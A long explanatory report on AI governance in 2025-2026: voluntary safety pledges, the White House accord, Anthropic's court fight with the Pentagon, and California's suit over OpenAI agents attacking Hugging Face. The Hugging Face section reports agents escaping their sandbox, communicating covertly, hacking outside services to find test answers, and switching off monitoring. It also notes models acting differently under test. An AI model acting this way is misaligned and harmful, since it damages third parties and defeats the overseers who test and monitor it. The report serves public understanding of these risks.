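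In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, the nonprofit that has since reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, counted twelve of these policies by March 2025: those of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. By that count, at most twelve of the twenty signers met the deadline. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those that did not. xAI had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and published one in August 2025.

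The deadline still seems to have had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their policies before they signed, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in the ten days before the Paris summit ended. For outsiders to notice when a company breaks a pledge, the pledge probably needs at least a deadline and a document that anyone can look for.

The promise not to build too dangerous a model has fared worse. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026. Neither change necessarily broke the Seoul text, because each company defines its own intolerable risks. Even if one had, the governments that hosted the summit had no legal means of objecting.

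Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety information until weeks later. In August 2025 Time magazine reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its safety work. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

### The White House accord of September 2026

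By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On September 29, President Donald Trump hosted about twenty technology executives and investors for lunch at the White House. Six of them signed a safety accord with him: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also attended, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), but his name is not among the signatures.

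Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then describes four layers of controls and audits.

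| Layer | What a company should do | What the company can decide for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and how much risk is too much |
| Internal review | Empower a team to confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How independent the team is of the people it checks |
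| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Whom to hire, what to show them and how often |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems | Which directors count as independent |

Banks manage risk in a similar way, but under a government supervisor. One team controls risks, another checks the controls, and auditors report to a committee of the board.

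The accord's wording is softer than some of the coverage suggested. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as mandating the four layers, but in Mascellino's account companies "should" establish them, which is a recommendation. The firmest wording comes near the end, where the signers write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. The natural reading is that the accord recommends the four layers to the whole industry and that six companies promise to adopt them, though they give no deadline.

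The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks this promise and names no one to enforce it. No public authority receives the audits, as Görgen points out, and the companies do not have to publish them. An auditor could therefore report serious failings to the board committee without anyone outside the company learning of them.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies would police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he also argued that AI models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. That argument also counts against the accord itself, which is an agreement to hire outside auditors. He pointed to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies to deal with misuse of AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies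 that broke the agreement, but did not say what they would be.

The accord's signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but each will hire its own auditor and report to its own board. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reported that Musk compared the arrangement to "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies assessing only their own. His comparison fits the nuclear industry's peer inspections better than it fits the accord.

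### What the accord changes, and what has followed

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that several signers already had some of these layers. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and METR has reviewed the company's risk reports. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, although it belongs to the nonprofit. For these two companies, the accord mostly describes what they already do.

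It could demand more of Meta and xAI, which did poorly in the summer's AI Safety Index. Google's position is less clear because the committee would presumably consist of Alphabet directors, who also oversee a search engine and an advertising business.

The accord does not include a standard for auditors to apply. One candidate is a framework for safety audits that AIUC, a startup that insures AI systems, published in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. The companies may also write their own standard. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July 2026 to create a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its planned tasks include deciding how companies should report incidents. At the beginning of October, it was not known whether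 this body would take over the work the accord describes.

Trump also promised to name an overseer within days and said a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

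The government now has a senior official in charge of AI, but it is unclear whether his job includes checking that six companies have hired auditors. No audit under the accord is publicly known. The closest equivalent is the assessment that METR staff made inside Anthropic in October, but Anthropic's own policy already provided for outside reviews.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, on November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore joined both agreements, while Google has joined only the White House accord.

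The Paris signers promise outside testing of models "where appropriate" and say they will share alerts about serious incidents with governments and competitors. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Paris text is weaker on testing than the White House accord, which calls for each company to have an external auditor without any such qualification. It is stronger on incidents, because the accord contains no comparable promise to warn others.

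The absence of the United States and China matters more than the wording, since most companies that can build frontier models are there. France and Canada can press OpenAI or Anthropic to keep a promise, but they have less power over American companies than the US government has.

### A first step, or companies marking their own work

Zuckerberg defended the White House accord, telling reporters that "this is a start." Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. The accord is easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments because a company either has an external auditor or doesn't, and the same is true of a board committee. A journalist, investor or senator can ask each of the six signers who its auditor is and when the last audit took place, and a refusal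 to answer would be informative.

Critics think this gives the companies too much credit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Tom Wheeler (2026), who used to regulate telephone and broadcasting companies as chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" just after a series of hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

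Amodei, one of the signers, said after the meeting that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion".

The record of the earlier pledges mostly supports the critics. Companies kept the pledges that were easy to verify and had deadlines, though some failed to keep even those. The accord contains commitments that can be verified but sets no deadline. Its external auditor, like the certifiers in the chemical industry, would assess whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether they are strict enough. Zuckerberg's defense depends on what comes next, and pledges do sometimes become enforceable.

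### How a pledge can gain force

A court would probably not treat the accord as a contract, because the companies received nothing definite in return for their promises. But a public promise can have legal consequences even without a contract.

#### Consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken promise can count as deception if it would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had not kept its privacy promises, and the settlement put the company under a binding order. In 2019, it paid $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. This route is slow, because the penalty came only after the regulator had turned Facebook's voluntary promises into an order.

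The accord's wording would make such a case harder, because a company can argue that it promised only "robust" controls, not controls that met any particular standard. The statement that each company is committed to the four layers is more useful to a regulator, especially against a company that had hired no auditor. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies. State attorneys general, however, can enforce their own consumer laws without federal approval.

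#### Negligence

Someone harmed by an AI system may sue the company for failing to take reasonable care. Courts often consider what the industry regards as good practice when deciding what care is reasonable, although they are not bound by it. If a signer skipped the external audit and its model then did serious damage, the victims' lawyers could show the jury a document in which the chief executive called such audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". This legal risk may give the companies more reason to comply than Trump's moral pressure does.

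#### Codification

Lawmakers can also turn a pledge into law. The signers of the accord wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Part of the companies' voluntary promises briefly became a legal duty in October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments. Biden issued an executive order that required companies to give the government their safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An executive order is much easier to remove than a statute because a new president can cancel it, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025.

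Congress does not seem close to passing such a law. Johnson said that technological progress had made a House task force's earlier proposals "obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". On the day of the accord, opponents in Congress blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board.

Codifying standards can also make weak ones official, as it did in oil drilling. At a meeting of the G7, a group of large democracies, AI executives proposed that companies and governments share oversight through common standards. To avoid weak standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept on condition that officials and civil society groups help write the standards and that someone can enforce them.

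#### Government contracts

A government can act faster as a customer than as a lawmaker. It could refuse to buy AI from any company without an external auditor, or write the accord's four layers into its contracts. If a company then broke those terms, the government could stop paying or cancel the contract.

A false statement about compliance could cost even more. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations, first raised by a whistleblower from the university, that it had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its defense and space agency contracts. The same law could give an engineer at an AI company a financial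 reason to report sham audits, so the government would not have to discover them itself.

An administration that wants to use its purchasing power this way can do so without a new law. But it may instead ask for terms that put fewer limits on an AI model.

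## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use

In the autumn of 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. The government labeled the company a risk to national security, and the two sides have been fighting over that label in court since March 2026. The government objected that Anthropic's own rules were too strict, while critics of AI companies usually complain that such rules are too weak.

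### Two limits in a contract

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, and by January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lethal autonomous warfare means letting a weapon choose and attack targets without a human decision.

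Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements, and AI could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of each person's life. The limits in Anthropic's contract therefore prohibited some uses that were legal.

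The limits were written terms that Anthropic could not enforce through the software. It also could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if someone had told it.

### Why the Pentagon wanted no restrictions

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include the words "any lawful use" in all its contracts for AI services. Under that clause, suppliers could not add limits on the Pentagon's use of a model beyond those in the law and the military's own rules. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power".

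Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also objected that a commander under attack could hardly wait for Anthropic to answer a call. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

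Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's records do not show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

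Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Donald Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

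The Pentagon wrote its justification afterward. Michael finished a four-page memo on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation does

Lawfare recounts that after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to infect classified military networks, Congress created the power that Hegseth cited first. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. After designating Anthropic, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products and told them to write the ban into their contracts with other firms. Contractors that had built Claude into military systems would have to replace it.

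Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law allowed. The government later conceded that he had no authority to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers also gave assurances that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Contractors could also use it under a general license to help write software for a national security system, the lawyers said, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

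Customers had to react before they knew any of this. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the measures.

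### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, so the company challenged them in two courts on March 9.

| | First law | Second law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
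| Early ruling | Suspended the designation on March 26 | Refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

#### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticizing the government, which the First Amendment forbids.

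Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for them. Much of the evidence came from Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years and had given the company a top secret security clearance in that time.

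Lin also found that Hegseth had given Anthropic no fair chance to respond and had misused the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She thought an open argument over contract terms was not such a risk.

The government's technical case changed as the lawsuit went on. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then stopped relying on the memo's claim and argued instead that Anthropic could hide harmful behavior in a later version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

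That answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because models can behave differently when they detect a test, as Anthropic's have. But the same problem affects every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. If the Pentagon can't be sure what is inside any advanced model, it has reason to be cautious about letting one control weapons, as Anthropic argued.

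#### The appeals ruling

The appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military supplies during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit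 the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The wording of the statutes may partly explain the disagreement. The 2018 act covers manipulation of a system by "any person", whereas the older law requires an adversary. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words showed it had other threats in mind.

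On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

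The designation under the 2018 act stands for now. The appeals court in Washington has no authority over Lin's court, so its decision did not overturn hers. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems under that act, even though a judge has found its parallel action under another law unconstitutional.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own moral rules, different parts of the same military system might come with different restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

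This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker justification for what the government did next. As Lawfare put it, "The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." Anthropic was trying only to keep its own product out of autonomous weapons, not to stop the military from building them. A supplier that may refuse a sale can normally offer a limited one instead, and the buyer can turn it down.

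Punishing the supplier also affects companies that were never part of the dispute. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. One of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens the range of activities that can count as a supply-chain risk. A company considering its own limits on military use now has to ask whether it could survive being labeled a security threat. Anthropic was able to take that risk, but a smaller company might not be.

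### What the other companies accepted

Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's lawful-use terms for classified work shortly before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the contract banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, although OpenAI had also accepted use for all lawful purposes. After criticism, the company added more explicit wording on surveillance.

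The two companies therefore claimed to protect much the same things. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer, but the difference between the contracts matters. A limit that depends on existing law and military policy can weaken when the government changes them, whereas Anthropic's limits would have stayed the same.

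Google, which had dropped its pledge against weapons work in 2025, reportedly accepted lawful-use terms for classified work in the spring of 2026. Some Google and OpenAI employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Because it had these alternatives, the Pentagon did not need Anthropic to give in. A company can keep a voluntary limit despite a powerful customer's anger, but this only keeps its own model out of the prohibited use, and the customer can do the same thing with a competitor's model. The limit would be more effective if several leading suppliers held to it together, or if Congress made it law.

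Anthropic kept its promise at serious financial risk, which is better evidence of commitment than a promise that carries no such risk. But it kept only the two limits it cared about most, and no outside party could have stopped it from giving those up too.

### Public power used against a safety rule

The government has treated Anthropic much more harshly for being too strict than it has treated companies that may be too lax. Anthropic's refusal to change two contract terms led to a ban across the federal government, while the White House accord, which Trump and Amodei both signed four days after the appeals ruling, sets no penalties.

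Officials with the power to block an AI company's products can use it to punish criticism or win better terms for the government, although people who want binding rules usually assume that officials would use their powers to make the companies safer. Congress anticipated some of this danger in Section 3252, which requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. The Pentagon's own regulations also call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Lin found that Hegseth had merely asserted that less drastic measures would not work, and that the risk assessment had come from Michael, the official negotiating the contract. These safeguards did not stop Hegseth from acting, but they gave Anthropic grounds to challenge him in court.

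## The Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents and the legal response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack under laws much older than the AI industry. He wants a court to treat the company's public assurances about safety as binding.

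### How the agents got out

OpenAI had reduced several models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and get online, then pooled what they discovered. KQED explains that they were looking for answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might be storing.

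The test was very poorly suited to agents that rarely give up. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had a correct answer, but some had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents noted that the activity was unethical and took no part.

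About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to California's court filing, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The damage was small for an attack of that size. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other public models and datasets. The agents also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

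The table follows OpenAI's own timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Began leaving messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | A team noticed some of this late in the month |
| July 4–8 | Overloaded an internal software service until it failed | Security staff closed known gaps, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume |
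| July 8–10 | Got back online and found login details for Hugging Face accounts | Did not notice |
| July 11–12 | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Did not notice |
| July 13–19 | Attacked OpenAI's internal systems and took control of a research cluster | Received a security alert on July 19 and began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | Connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack and announced this publicly |

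Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring alerted it and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI has claimed it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been notified. Even on OpenAI's timeline, the alert came a week after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

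### The warnings that came first

Months before the attack, two employees emailed OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures in response. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

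OpenAI concedes part of this criticism, writing that the incident "should never have occurred." It had already built monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version of the monitors it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the outage in early July also did not know what another team had seen in May.

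OpenAI also points out that it had tested the environment beforehand and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. That is a reasonable defense of the first escape but a much weaker one of the second, because by July 8 the agents had already got online once and brought down an internal service, and OpenAI restarted the tests without finding out how far the problem went.

In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May, nearly two months before the main attack. California alleges that agents also gained access to databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress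 monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described a string of them at every major AI laboratory.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped its research models from running code or using tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could safely resume. On August 18, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model is rewarded for completing tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

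OpenAI also moved risky work into more isolated environments and extended its monitoring to all tool-using tests of its more capable models. If the monitors raise a severe alarm, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, but it too suspended some training that summer after Claude took unauthorized actions.

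OpenAI chose all these measures itself and can relax them. Its announcement of the pause does not mention the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release. Outsiders got more information than usual. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behavior.

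Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. They allege that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and they worry that it may retreat from a recent safety commitment. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI denies both claims and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Nobody has established which account is right, but the dispute may discourage other employees from giving warnings like those executives reportedly ignored before the attack.

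### From a public assurance to a legal claim

Hacking laws don't fit the attack well because they generally punish people who break into a computer on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offense is to "knowingly hack a website" and that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear.

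Consumer protection law avoids this problem because it concerns what the company told people. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of the three is enough. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in criminal law. The attorney general must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive.

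A company's safety policy can therefore become evidence against it. If the company advertises that it monitors every test of its most dangerous models and then skips the monitoring, customers cannot sue to make it monitor the tests, but the attorney general can sue over the misleading statement.

### California's complaint

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. His two claims do not depend on the memorandum that the nonprofit signed with his office in 2025.

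#### Misleading assurances

Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments that could contain them. He alleges that the company actually broke its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

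OpenAI's August account supports part of this case, since the company admits that its monitors were not running on the tests and that it missed early signs. Bonta still has to identify specific statements that were false or misleading when OpenAI made them. A promise of "robust" safeguards is harder to disprove than a promise to monitor every test. OpenAI could also argue that people who pay for ChatGPT do not choose it because of how the company tests unreleased models. Some business customers probably care about a supplier's security, but the argument may limit how much money a court orders OpenAI to return.

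The complaint relies heavily on the claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company has admitted this to his office but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The total doesn't show how serious the incidents were, and some may have been trivial. But if the figures are right, people who relied on the company's disclosures knew of at most a third of them.

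#### Public nuisance

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a whole community or a large number of people. Polluting a river and blocking a road are familiar examples. Bonta argues that the company's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet, and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from them.

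This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised, so it would also apply to a company that had never published a safety policy. It is also the more legally ambitious of the two claims. Most of the known harm fell on a few organizations, and OpenAI has tightened its controls since then, so Bonta will need to persuade the court that the danger to everyone else is real and continuing. The number and variety of the later incidents will matter a great deal to that argument.

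#### The dispute over information

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so. He said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and cited the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack.

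The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out has some merit, because no other laboratory is known to face a similar suit from California. But a prosecutor does not have to sue every company, and the Hugging Face attack was larger and better documented than most of the others. The suit also gives Bonta a stronger way to obtain the records, since a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over.

#### What the state wants

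Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. He also seeks the return of any money the company obtained improperly, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of that penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, which is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect.

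The court's order could matter more than the money. An order based only on deception might let OpenAI comply by changing what it tells the public, without making its tests any safer. An order to end a nuisance could cover the tests too. If the court required the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI adopted in August, the company could no longer drop them by revising a policy. But a judge would then have to supervise technical precautions that need to change every few months.

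### Other states and other harms

On August 3, before California sued, a coalition of 15 other states led by Iowa demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states told the company to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also wanted it to stop its most aggressive hacking tests until it could show that it ran them "in a controlled and responsible way".

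Alabama, one of the 15, followed with a subpoena that the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on August 24. It requests the names of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out. The coalition's letter had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. Investigators have an obvious reason to talk to these employees, but people may be less willing to raise concerns internally if a state can later obtain their names.

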